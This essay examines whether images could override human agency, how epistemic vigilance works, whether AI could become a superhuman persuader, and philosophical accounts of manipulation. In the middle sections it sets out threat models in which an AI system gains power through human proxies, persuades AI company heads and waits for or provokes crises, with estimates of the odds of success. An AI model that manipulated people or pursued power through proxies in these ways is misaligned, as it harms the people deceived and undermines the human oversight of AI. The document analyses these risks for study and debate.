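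Someone attacking an artificial network gets useful feedback at every step, as does a newspaper that counts clicks on its headlines. But a stimulus that was halfway to overriding a person might have no visible effect, so whoever was testing it wouldn't know it was worth improving.

Suppose one in $2^{40}$ possible one-minute videos, or about one in a trillion, would override a viewer's agency. Showing that many videos to one viewer would take about two million years. A million viewers could get through them in about two years, provided the same video worked on all of them. But if only one in $2^{100}$ worked, eight billion people would need about 300 trillion years. Nobody knows how rare a working video would be, or whether there are any.

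An experiment on monkeys shows how much feedback helps in finding effective stimuli. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues looked for barely visible changes to pictures that would alter the activity of neurons at a late stage of visual processing. Neuroscientists had thought such changes unlikely to have much effect, but searches guided by feedback found effective ones for most of the pictures tested. Random changes did much less, which Guo and colleagues think is why the field had underestimated how sensitive these neurons are. So the fact that nobody has come across a mind-controlling image by chance is only weak evidence that none exists.

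But the search relied on electrodes implanted in a monkey's brain. On each of six days, the researchers recorded how its neurons responded to altered pictures, in sessions averaging about five hours. They then updated a computer model of the neurons and used it to design the next day's pictures. For the smallest alterations, the effect grew 2.7 times between the second day and the sixth. Even then, the researchers had only changed how strongly particular groups of neurons fired while the monkey looked at a screen, and hadn't controlled anything it did.

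Researchers can also get feedback without surgery. *MindPilot* (2026) describes a system that uses EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to guide an image generator. The system scores pictures by how closely the brain's response to each one matches a target, then uses the better ones to generate more. The paper calls this kind of search "comparatively underexplored". EEG combines the signals of huge numbers of neurons, so it gives far less detail than implanted electrodes do.

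One reader of "Trojan Sky" thought the attackers' methods worked badly because they could only broadcast at the Earth and got little feedback. Ngo replied that lack of data wasn't the main problem, because powerful AI systems could create humans to experiment on. Another reader predicted that if anyone uploads a human mind to a computer, someone will try to optimise stimuli against it. That person could inspect every signal inside the upload and reset it after each attempt, so it wouldn't remember earlier attempts. But a stimulus that worked on the upload would still have to work on the living person, whose brain would have changed since the upload.

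## The case that the mind resists control through the senses

A search for a controlling picture can succeed only if pictures can act on people in the way the search assumes. One reader who argued with the commenter under "Trojan Sky" doubted that they can. The reader argued that sight affects behaviour through a layer of "it looks like X" judgements, which carries far less information than the eyes take in.

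### What a look passes on

Suppose a person's visual system sorts whatever they look at into one of 10,000 categories, such as dog, staircase or angry face. If all the categories are equally likely, a single look passes on

$$\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}.$$

At three looks a second, looks can pass on at most about 40 bits per second, compared with the commenter's figure of 8 million for the visual system as a whole. They pass on much less in a familiar kitchen, where people can mostly guess what they are about to see.

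Nothing later in the brain can recover what this step discards. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the picture, $Y$ the category and $Z$ what the person does. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y) \le 13.3 \text{ bits},$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a friend looks at a photograph and texts you the word "dog", you can study the text for a week without learning the breed. Similarly, if someone recognises two pictures as the same thing, both must make each possible act equally likely, however cleverly somebody has arranged the pixels in one of them. The sceptic thought adverts fit this pattern, because they affect people in much the same way as seeing the same events in person would.

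A channel this narrow could still allow precise control, since 13 bits are enough to pick one errand out of about 8,000. But the influencer has to work with categories that already mean something to the viewer. A picture of a snake makes people step back, but no category makes them post a stranger's letter. To make a picture prompt that errand, the influencer would first have to agree on a signal with the viewer, who could refuse.

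In a minute, 180 looks could convey about 2,400 bits, enough for a story. Speech can convey about as much. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a finding that speech carries information at a similar rate across 17 languages, about 39 bits per second, because faster languages pack less into each syllable. If the sceptic is right, an influencer could do little more with pictures than with speech.

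The best reply is that what people see can affect their behaviour by routes other than recognition. Flashing lights can cause a seizure whether or not the person recognises anything. A glance also shows where things are, and placing an object in one of 10,000 positions would add another 13 bits. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that much of the complexity of behaviour may lie in the body, lower-level neural control and feedback from the senses, which a stimulus might disturb directly. These routes could plausibly produce a flinch or a stumble, but nobody has shown that any of them could determine which planned action a person takes.

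### Data and commands

Another reader compared the brain to a secure computer system. Security engineers try to keep the data a system works on apart from the commands that direct it. On a website that fails to do this, a visitor can type text into the name box that the database runs as a command, perhaps deleting its records. The reader thought an advert was only data, because the brain interprets it on its own terms and in pursuit of its own goals. To override the viewer, a screensnake's pattern would have to act as a command instead of being processed as a snake's colouring. If the brain does keep data and commands apart, optimising an advert will make it more appealing but won't turn it into an override.

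The commenter replied that most things people see and hear cross the boundary to some extent, though self-correction usually keeps the effect from lasting. The reader had already suggested a possible example, very low sound of around 19 hertz, which reportedly produces a feeling of dread. Even that might be an evolved response to caves or large predators, in which case the brain is still interpreting data.

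The comparison with computers is also weaker support for the sceptic than it seems. Engineers have to work to keep data and commands separate, and break-ins happen when they fail. Evolution didn't have to keep them separate. When a child burns her hand on a stove, she takes in data that helps direct her hand from then on. But data can influence behaviour without necessarily letting anyone else control it. A feeling of dread, for example, doesn't direct the listener towards any particular action. When the reader asked for a phenomenon that clearly acted as a command rather than as data, the commenter suggested cults. The reader replied that cult members still behave like human beings with unusual priorities, not like zombies.

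### Why a pattern that works on everyone might have to mean something

The sceptic also doubted that a controlling picture would work on different people, from different angles or in different moods. If a pattern worked on one person in ten, from a fifth of viewing angles and in a quarter of moods, and these three factors were independent, a random exposure would have a 1 in 200 chance of working.

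An influencer could look for a more robust pattern by testing each candidate on many people, in many moods and from many viewing angles, and keeping the one that most often produced the chosen act. But a pattern that works on many brains has to rely on something they share, and much of what people share is what things mean to them. A photograph of a crying baby, for example, will affect most people from most angles.

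Artificial networks offer some support for this. The commenter conceded that adversarial pictures that fool networks trained on different data tend to look more reasonable to people. The sceptic expected these pictures also to be closer to the things they are mistaken for by measures that don't depend on human judgement, such as pixel-by-pixel comparison. Every easily confused picture the sceptic had seen was similar in this way. This suggests that a true adversarial example for humans would be a picture that people take for, say, a cat even though it is nothing like one by any such measure, but the sceptic knew of no such picture.

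This test is rough because moving a cat from one side of a photograph to the other changes most of the pixels around it, so two pictures of the same cat may look very different when compared pixel by pixel. The commenter also replied, more convincingly, that familiar responses can still be dangerous. The brain pathways that work reliably in everyone are probably familiar ones, but a skilled optimiser might be able to activate them much more strongly than anything in ordinary life does. Such a stimulus would work through hunger, fear or affection, and the viewer could still weigh those feelings against other things unless they were extraordinarily strong.

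### Defences against persuaders

People evolved among others who wanted things from them, even if they may not have evolved to resist an automated search for their weaknesses. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans therefore have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Speakers want to affect their listeners, and a lie sometimes does that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, listening would often leave them worse off. Yet people communicate constantly, which suggests that they can judge whom to trust well enough to benefit from it. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking through a crowd, where people can relax because they are all watching where the others are going, mostly without noticing that they do it.

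On this account, people can understand a statement without accepting it. An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had seemed to show otherwise. Participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then learned whether each was true or false. Those distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had at first believed everything they read. But participants could infer nothing further from learning that a Monishna isn't a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", this tendency disappeared. Anyone who wants a person to make a sacrifice usually has to talk about things that matter to that person, and people check claims about such things.

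Children start checking what people tell them at an early age. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by age two they often try to correct statements they believe are false. Four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will give false information.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, extended its argument in *Not Born Yesterday*. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes him as saying that people "veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas". Mercier sees the repeated failures of demagogues and advertisers as evidence that mass persuasion is hard. He also admits giving twenty euros to a stranger who said he was a doctor and had lost his wallet. Once Mercier had accepted that the man was a doctor, trusting him with the money made sense, and calling him a fraud to his face would have been awkward.

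Vigilance evaluates what others communicate, so it defends people against lies and bad arguments but not against the meaningless patterns that the override view is about. Sperber and colleagues write that the same communicative acts trigger both comprehension and vigilance. A flickering pattern that asserts nothing may trigger neither. Against such patterns, the sceptic has to rely on the narrowness of recognition.

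The defence may be weak even against lies. Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably distinguishes truth from falsehood. In experiments, people's average accuracy at detecting lies has rarely exceeded 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Police and customs officers are unreliable too. If one statement in ten is a lie and a listener judges both lies and truths with 60 per cent accuracy, six out of every seven statements the listener judges to be lies will be true.

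Shieber thinks people are mainly watching for social status. Antonakis and Dalgas asked adults and children to judge how competent politicians looked in photographs, and these judgements predicted real election results with more than 70 per cent accuracy. If Shieber is right, an influencer can get past people's vigilance by seeming important.

Sperber and colleagues had already conceded that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. They put more weight on judgments of competence and motive. For example, you might trust Joan's opinion of Japanese prints, but not when she is selling one. Street similarly argues that people judging whether someone is lying make "informed, adaptive judgments in a low-diagnostic world". When a speaker's behaviour reveals little, it makes sense to rely on context. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people can read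 lies in faces, but weaker evidence against vigilance in general.

*The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) attributes the reliability of what people tell each other mostly to the honesty of speakers and only slightly to the vigilance of listeners. If so, people are safe mainly because few speakers try to deceive them, and a persistent deceiver would meet much weaker defences than everyday life suggests.

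Traditions of Conflict agrees with Mercier that people aren't generally gullible. But if people reject messages that clash with their beliefs and plans, deceivers can send them messages that fit. Vigilance may even have made deception more elaborate. The review cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that competing shamans developed increasingly impressive performances to convince observers of their powers.

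Kubsch (2026) argues in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that Mercier is right about human speakers but not about AI. A person who speaks confidently risks their reputation if they are wrong. Developers train AI models to produce what readers prefer, so the models can sound just as confident with no reputation at stake.

Kubsch imagines a student asking why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. An AI system answers that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so some of its energy is lost. This is wrong, because gravity returns that energy on the way down, and the ball loses energy when it hits the floor. The student might sense that the answer doesn't fit but accept it because it sounds technical. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) similarly suggests that AI-generated text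 may not activate defences that evolved for judging human sources. Both arguments are mainly theoretical, and Kubsch says that nobody has yet measured this kind of vigilance when an AI system is confidently wrong.

### How societies adapt

People also protect each other. In an online discussion of superhuman persuasion, one participant described a friend's view that societies, unlike software, react to new exploits and even to strange events they can't explain. A server can be hacked suddenly, but a society has time to notice and push back. The villagers in "Trojan Sky" push back through their rules, and Shaman's guards put on earmuffs before removing the glitchers' gags.

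The history of the confidence trick shows the strength and limits of this defence. Around 1850, Samuel Thompson approached people in New York and Philadelphia as if he were an old acquaintance, complained that nobody trusted anyone any more, and bet that they wouldn't trust him with their watches. Some handed them over, and Thompson became the first person to be called a con man. In Herman Melville's novel *The Confidence-Man* (1857), which Shieber discusses, con men dupe steamboat passengers even though a placard on board offers a reward for an impostor and the barber hangs up a sign saying "No trust". Mercier lost his twenty euros to a similar trick about 150 years after Thompson.

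Adaptation also depends on somebody raising the alarm. Suppose each person affected by a stimulus has a one in a thousand chance of doing so publicly. After about 700 victims, there is a roughly even chance that someone has raised the alarm, and after a million it is practically certain. But someone who targets only 50 people has a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice. Society's defences therefore work much better against a broadcast than against an attack on a few chosen people. They also work badly inside groups that shut out criticism. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group of believers that doesn't welcome dissenters and in which even a neutral observer struggled to get interviews.

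The participant who reported the friend's view disagreed with it. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity. An AI system could also wait for a crisis, or it could back many people at once and concentrate on those who made progress.

### What long observation would change

The objection that people differ would largely fail against an optimiser that could watch one person closely for years. Its pattern would only have to work on that person, and it could learn their moods and wait for the right one. The evidence from artificial networks would also matter less, since the pattern wouldn't have to carry over from one system to another.

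Vigilance would also weaken. The optimiser would have information about what the person already believed and whose opinion they respected, and it could give accurate, useful answers for years before telling a lie. Even three-year-olds take an informant's past accuracy into account when deciding whom to trust. Friends and relatives might notice a change in the person, but strangers would have little reason to react.

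The bottleneck would survive better, because it depends on how people see, not on what an influencer knows about them. But it could widen with time, as it does when someone learns Morse code and starts to hear words in what used to be beeps. In "Trojan Sky", after weeks of practice, the boy can trace with his fingers the gestures that match the glitchers' mumbling. An influencer could teach a person new categories in the same way, as long as the person kept paying attention. The boundary between data and commands would be no stronger or weaker than before, since watching someone might reveal a leak but wouldn't create one.

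Even with long observation, an optimiser would find strong effects long before weak ones. Suppose a person does something half the time, and the optimiser tests whether a certain pattern raises that to 52 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, the test needs about 4,900 trials, or seven weeks at 100 a day. Testing 100 such patterns one after another would take more than 13 years, and the person would change in the meantime. If a pattern raised the rate to 70 per cent, about 50 trials would be enough, and the optimiser could test 100 candidates in seven weeks. A more efficient search would find both kinds of effect faster, but it would still find the strong ones much sooner. In most people, the strong effects are likely to come from things they already want, fear or care about.

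## The case that persuasion can do the work without overriding anyone

If the strongest effects come from what people already want, an influencer has little reason to look for a way to override their agency. It is easier to give someone a reason to run an errand and rely on that person's own planning to get it done. Because they now want to do it, they will find the keys, work round a cancelled train and try again the next morning, without further effort from the influencer.

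### Borrowed reliability

The reliability condition doesn't apply here, because someone who has been persuaded is in control throughout and has no capture to recover from. The plan ends early only if the person no longer has their reason for following it.

Suppose an influencer tells someone a false story, and on average the person comes across a convincing reason to doubt it once a month. The chance that they still believe it is about 99 per cent after eight hours, 79 per cent after a week and about one in 190,000 after a year. Lies therefore suit short plans, but for a long plan the influencer does better to offer the person a real benefit, as an employer does by paying wages, because then there is no deception to discover.

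Co-option can work even on someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the influencer is doing. Economists illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who convicts anyone at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, so investigations that settled every case would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of them. But suppose the prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates all the guilty defendants and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The share of defendants it implicates is

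$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6.$$

Half of these people are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The prosecutor has doubled the conviction rate without lying, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. The scheme relies on the judge following the evidence every time, so a more erratic judge would be harder to steer.

A persuader still needs something to offer. *Levels of superpersuasion*, which ranks persuaders from worse than human up to total control, points out that much human persuasion is a kind of exchange. A car salesman can offer a ride in a fast car, and an employer can offer money and status. An AI system has none of these by default. It also lacks a mother's hold over her son. If he forgets her flowers on Mother's Day, he will have to face her the next time he visits, but he can close his laptop on an AI. The AI's main asset would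 be good advice, which could make it a trusted authority in someone's life.

### Leaders and their proxies

Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte all gained enormous power by human means. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concludes that an AI system could do the same through human proxies. It is the full reply to the friend who trusted societies to push back. Dictators have never had complete control, because other people constrained them, but they could order their subjects to build weapons and factories. The post argues that this much power would be enough for an AI system that wanted to do without humans eventually.

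The obvious objection is that famous persuaders were lucky in their circumstances, and *Levels of superpersuasion* argues this for several of them. Rasputin's hold over the Russian royal couple depended largely on their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and people who didn't share that belief murdered him. Steve Jobs was famous for bending others to his view of reality, but this had little effect outside the sale of computers and phones.

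Hitler's speeches provide a better test, because there are records of where he gave them. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) collected data on his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which at least 4.5 million people attended in total. During that time the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent to more than 37 per cent. They compared changes in the vote in places he visited with changes in similar places he didn't. The speeches had a negligible effect, except in the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed a short, intense and one-sided campaign. This is good evidence against the idea that his oratory won over whole towns. It is weaker evidence about his leadership of the party, whose effects would have reached the places he never visited.

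*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers that luck can't fully explain how dictators gain power, because an explicit, ruthless desire for power is rare in general but common among dictators. But the trait could be common among them because it is mostly people with that desire who try to become dictators, and luck could still decide which of them succeed. The post's other answer, that an AI system can back many proxies at once, is more convincing.

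If each proxy had a 1 per cent chance of taking power, and their chances were independent, 300 proxies would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But their chances wouldn't be independent if they were all waiting for the same crisis. Suppose a crisis has a 20 per cent chance of happening in any decade, and each proxy has a 5 per cent chance of success if it does and none otherwise. Each proxy's overall chance is still 1 per cent, but no number of proxies can raise the chance that at least one succeeds above 20 per cent for that decade. Waiting longer would help more than adding proxies, since the chance of at least one crisis in five decades is 67 per cent. Provoking a crisis would also help more, and much of Leninism, according to the post, is advice on how to do that.

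A proxy who takes power may also stop listening to the AI system. The system would have to keep persuading a new dictator who has their own aims and many other advisers. According to the post, modern surveillance would help dictators control their subordinates, but the post doesn't explain what would keep the dictator loyal to the AI system.

### A few people or a great many

An AI system may not need to take over a country. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that its first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who already expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone, are biased towards things they helped to make. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to enormous numbers of people, so winning over one company head could matter more than winning over a city.

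This approach requires a fairly high success rate. If a method works on one person in a thousand, trying it on 50 well-placed people gives only about a 5 per cent chance of persuading at least one of them. If it works on one in twenty, the chance rises to 92 per cent.

The weaker method works far better on a mass audience than on a particular person. It persuades only one person in a thousand, but in an audience of ten million that is about ten thousand people. If their responses are independent, the total will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. For donations or votes, it doesn't matter which ten thousand people respond, but the method is nearly useless for getting a particular engineer to hand over a password.

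The method may also put some people off. If it drives away one person in two thousand, the net gain in votes drops to five thousand. Ten thousand people would also be hard to keep quiet, though those who are pleased with what they got would have no reason to report it.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that most religions have grown mainly through high birth rates, conquest or adoption by rulers, because converting adults one at a time is slow when they already hold competing beliefs. It argues that an AI system would find converts more easily, since people are more willing to believe in a god that answers prayers. It cites people who have become deluded while talking to chatbots and damaged their own lives, though it notes that they are probably more mentally ill than average.

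### Combining the best human persuaders

Great salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each fail with most of the people they meet, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. A persuader who had all their skills and chose the right approach for each listener would outdo any one of them. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a member of the team that wrote a scenario about rapid AI progress, similarly argues that a superintelligent AI system could combine the charm of Bill Clinton, the statecraft of Otto von Bismarck and the appeal of Taylor Swift. A reader who is immune to Steve Jobs may still trust a favourite writer for thinking clearly.

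How much this would add depends on whether different styles of persuasion win over different people. Suppose there are 20 styles and each works on 5 per cent of the population. If each works on a different 5 per cent, someone who always chose the right style could persuade everyone. If susceptibility to one style is independent of susceptibility to the others, they could persuade 64 per cent. If the same trusting people fall for all 20, they could still persuade only 5 per cent. The persuader must also choose well at the start, because a clumsy first attempt may put the listener on guard.

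*Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that very fine tailoring probably wouldn't help much, since advertisers, social movements and religions already adapt their messages to different groups. It tentatively puts the limit at about a hundred types of person, beyond which further tailoring would make little difference. That would limit the gains from knowing each individual in detail, though a persuader who could tailor its messages well to a hundred types would still be better than any human.

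### When persuaders compete

Persuaders usually have rivals. In the courtroom example, if a defence lawyer could order a decisive test for everyone the prosecutor's investigation implicated, half of them would be cleared and the conviction rate would fall back to 30 per cent. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, showed that competition tends to bring out more information when every persuader has a wide enough choice of evidence to reveal. Their *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) showed that, in general, competition can increase or reduce the information revealed, depending on what evidence each side can produce. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's scheme still works if the defence can't afford the test.

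Wu and Ye (2021) found much the same with real people in a laboratory study, also called *Competition in Persuasion*. A lone persuader revealed only noisy evidence, and the listener followed the persuader's suggestions. When two competing persuaders revealed evidence publicly, one after the other, the listener got more information in total.

Competition protects people only while both sides can be heard. Selb and Munzert cite research by Adena and colleagues on German radio, which was mostly hostile to the Nazis before 1933. Places with better reception supported the party less during that period, but the pattern reversed soon after the party took over broadcasting. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thought that if AI made everyone a good persuader, more people would compete for power and power would end up more evenly spread. Another possibility raised in the comments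 is that the few people who own the most expensive machines would use them to keep power for themselves.

A writer for a play-money prediction market became the target of this competition after opening a bet on whether the site's users could persuade them to settle it as "yes". The writer promised to try hard to settle it as "no" and would have put their chance of holding out at about 80 per cent. Users threatened bad ratings and offered cat pictures. The most persistent, a man called Tony, used AI to find personal details online and to help write daily messages that alternated between aggressive and conciliatory. He then met the writer, turned out to be pleasant, and explained that he had a side bet with his son. The writer settled the bet as "yes" after users had pledged about $4,000 to charity.

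The writer weighed the offers and took them, so nothing here overrode the writer's agency. The writer concluded that persuasion provokes its own opposition, because whenever one side pushed, so did the other. A reader disagreed, citing peer pressure, where one person suggests a beer and soon the whole group is chanting "drink!" The reader also thought the writer's price had been low, and that a result anyone could buy for $4,000 showed little about other people. That criticism is fair, because the writer had little to lose by giving in and admitted that refusing to be persuaded by anything would have made the experiment pointless.

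### Slow feedback and a possible ceiling

Persuasion is also hard to optimise because its most important results take a long time to appear. A shop learns within minutes whether a customer has bought something, but someone building a political movement may wait years to find out whether a speech helped. One sceptic argued that developers can't train AI models to be highly persuasive because they have no scalable way to measure how persuasive an answer was. Another commenter replied that a company that is paid for each sale could train a model on large numbers of real customers. Training on simulated customers would be quicker, but the model might learn tricks that work only on the simulation.

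The objection is therefore much stronger for large, slow aims than for small, quick ones. *Levels of superpersuasion* mentions the psychologist B. F. Skinner's warning that advances in behavioural science would make it common to control whole populations on the scale Hitler achieved. That didn't happen, because the science turned out to be too hard.

Human persuasion may also be close to its limit already. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that evolution has probably refined persuasion far more than mathematical ability, because persuading others has long helped people to have children. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* responds by comparing persuasion to running. If nature imposed a speed limit of 15 miles per hour, many athletes would bunch together just below it. Instead, Usain Bolt stands out, which suggests that he is an extreme case in a large population and that the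 limit is higher. The post makes the same argument about Bill Clinton's charisma.

The comparison with a runner leaves out the listener. A persuader needs another person to agree, and someone who doesn't want a car may refuse even a perfect salesman. Even so, the best human persuaders aren't at the limit of what is possible in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat elite debaters, though it only tied with coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed.

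### No mind control, but large effects

Supporters of the persuasion view can accept most of what sceptics say about mind control. *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself, and its author is inclined to agree. A chess program far better than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, and a persuader limited to words may be similarly constrained. The author would be surprised by anything stronger than a great many personalised persuaders, each about as good as history's most charismatic leaders.

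That would still be alarming. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which only weakly predicts superhuman persuasion, warns that people may imagine instant hypnosis, decide it is impossible and dismiss the whole subject. It describes something more like a few steps beyond a very good salesman. Self-control wouldn't protect people from such a persuader, because someone who has accepted a bad plan will use their self-control to carry it out. Like the judge, they would need a second investigation by someone with different interests.

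## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Persuading someone and overriding their agency could both get them to sign the same form. To find out whether the two differ in kind, we can keep the result fixed and vary how it comes about. Suppose there are four ways a company could try to get Tonya to sign up for three years of a video service.

- *The pattern.* A flickering image makes her pick up a pen and sign, whatever she thinks of the service.
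- *The feed.* During a free trial, software tries different clips on her and keeps whatever brings her back soonest. After a month she craves the next clip, and she signs so as not to lose it.
- *The reviews.* The company has a hundred customer reviews, sixty of them complaints. It shows her ten of the forty favourable ones, all genuine.
- *The argument.* An AI system that argues far better than any human gives her a sound argument for signing, which means that the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. She checks each step, agrees and signs.

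Most people would call the pattern mind control and the argument persuasion. They would probably call the feed and the reviews manipulation, though with less confidence. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is and classify these cases differently.

### Going round someone's reason

People often say that manipulators bypass their victims' reason, but this is too strict a definition if it means producing behaviour without any input from the victim's deliberation. Of the four cases, only the pattern does that, and nobody has found such an image. Tonya can weigh her craving against the price, she draws conclusions from the reviews, and she goes through the argument line by line. She could also deliberate about Irving's guilt trips and nagging. The definition would therefore leave out almost everything people complain about when they say that someone manipulated them.

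A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. That includes guilt trips, but also many influences that nobody minds. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing new, and a candidate who wears a suit to an interview gives the employer little evidence of what they are usually like. One could reply that appeals to emotion are sometimes rational, since smokers have good reason to be afraid. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we still have to work out which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which the definition was supposed to settle.

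*Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers a wording between these two, describing manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The pattern, the feed and the reviews all seem to fit this description. It helps identify clear cases, but people who disagree about a difficult one will probably also disagree about what respect requires.

### Influence that stays out of sight

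Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are usually open, because people can tell when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. The reviews fit this definition well, since Tonya doesn't know about the sixty complaints.

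However, a lot of manipulation is obvious. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives examples. A father who thinks New York is dangerous spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. A man competing for a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and makes no secret of his aim. She relapses during a stressful time. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt that she should remain childless.

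Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly guilt-trip others are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. On their view, once the target sees the influence, it becomes one more thing to take into account. Klenk objects that whether a car salesman had manipulated a buyer would then depend on whether the buyer saw through him. That isn't a serious problem, because whether a liar deceives someone also depends on the listener. Zaire is a much better counterexample, because she understands the influence completely and it still works on her.

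An override would work even if its target knew about it. In "Trojan Sky", knowing about screensnakes protects the villagers only as long as they don't look. If a notice on Tonya's screen explained what the pattern was about to do, the pattern would be just as strong without being hidden. So secrecy can't be what separates an override from persuasion.

### Bad reasons, tricks and pressure

Other accounts focus on how an influence relates to a person's reasons. Moti Gorin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Jason Hanna suggests that manipulators use non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. In 2025 Massimo Renzo argued that manipulators exploit people's ability to act for reasons to stop them from responding properly to the reasons they have. Renzo writes that the victim's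 agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself".

On Renzo's account, manipulators always rely on co-option, but a person can co-opt someone without manipulating them. For example, an employer who pays a fair wage uses a worker's aims without making the worker respond badly to them.

One difficulty for all three is saying which reasons count. Suppose the subscription really would suit Tonya, and the company hides the complaints to overcome her irrational dislike of contracts. She then does what she has most reason to do, but Renzo can still call this manipulation because she does it for the wrong reason. The answer is less clear on Hanna's wording, because it is hard to say whether Tonya's deliberation got worse or better.

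The reviews are easiest to explain as trickery. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and that manipulators try to make people fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters little to the choice. On this view a true statement can be a trick. If the company picked ten of its hundred reviews at random, all ten would be favourable only about once in 20,000 tries. Unlike the judge in the courtroom example, Tonya doesn't know how her evidence was produced. She assumes that she is seeing something like a random sample, so she concludes that nearly every customer is happy. If she had known that the company would show her ten good reviews whatever most customers thought, she would have learned only that it had at least ten.

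The company might answer that it has to show some reviews before others, so no selection is neutral. The encyclopedia describes a counterexample to a similar defence of steering people's choices, in which a man on a crowded subway train deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other on such a train, but that doesn't excuse him.

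Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which can work without creating any false belief. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor might get a patient to agree to take a drug by making it clear that she would be upset if he refused. But Iago destroys Othello by planting false suspicions about his wife, without needing to pressure him. Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some of it works this way.

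Noggle's Mistake Account, published in 2025, treats both trickery and pressure as ways of leading people into mistakes. Trickery causes mistakes about what to believe, feel or attend to, while pressure causes *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own judgement of what would be best. This fits a parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging for a new phone while still thinking it a bad idea. It fits less well if the parent decides, perhaps sensibly, that a quiet house is worth buying the phone for. Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, accepts there that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people.

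The account is plausible when applied to the feed. If Tonya thinks the subscription is a waste of money but can't bear to miss the next clip, the feed has led her into akrasia. If she has decided that she enjoys the clips enough to pay for them, a mistake is harder to find, and other people's disapproval of her choice isn't evidence of one. Sarah Skwire likewise argued that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller were too quick to suspect manipulation when poorer people chose differently from them.

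*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) retells a story by Joel Rudinow that is difficult even for the Mistake Account to explain. A man called Smith asks for a bed in a psychiatric clinic, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with the police, who have talked him down, and the officer admits him. Smith fooled the police but not the admitting officer, who responded sensibly to a situation Smith had created. Yet it seems natural to say that Smith manipulated the officer too.

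Smith changed the officer's circumstances but not the officer's values. Renzo's earlier work distinguishes these two ways of influencing someone. Soldiers who use civilians as shields give the enemy a new reason not to shoot, whereas people who brainwash a child soldier implant new values. The feed does a little of both, because it changes what Tonya wants, which makes refusing more unpleasant.

### Not caring whether someone sees the reasons

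Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person might have for doing so. By this definition the father, the rival and the advertisers are all manipulating, however open they are about it. So is a parent who sings a baby to sleep, though most people wouldn't call that manipulation. Klenk can accept this, because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects it is often permissible with young children. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation.

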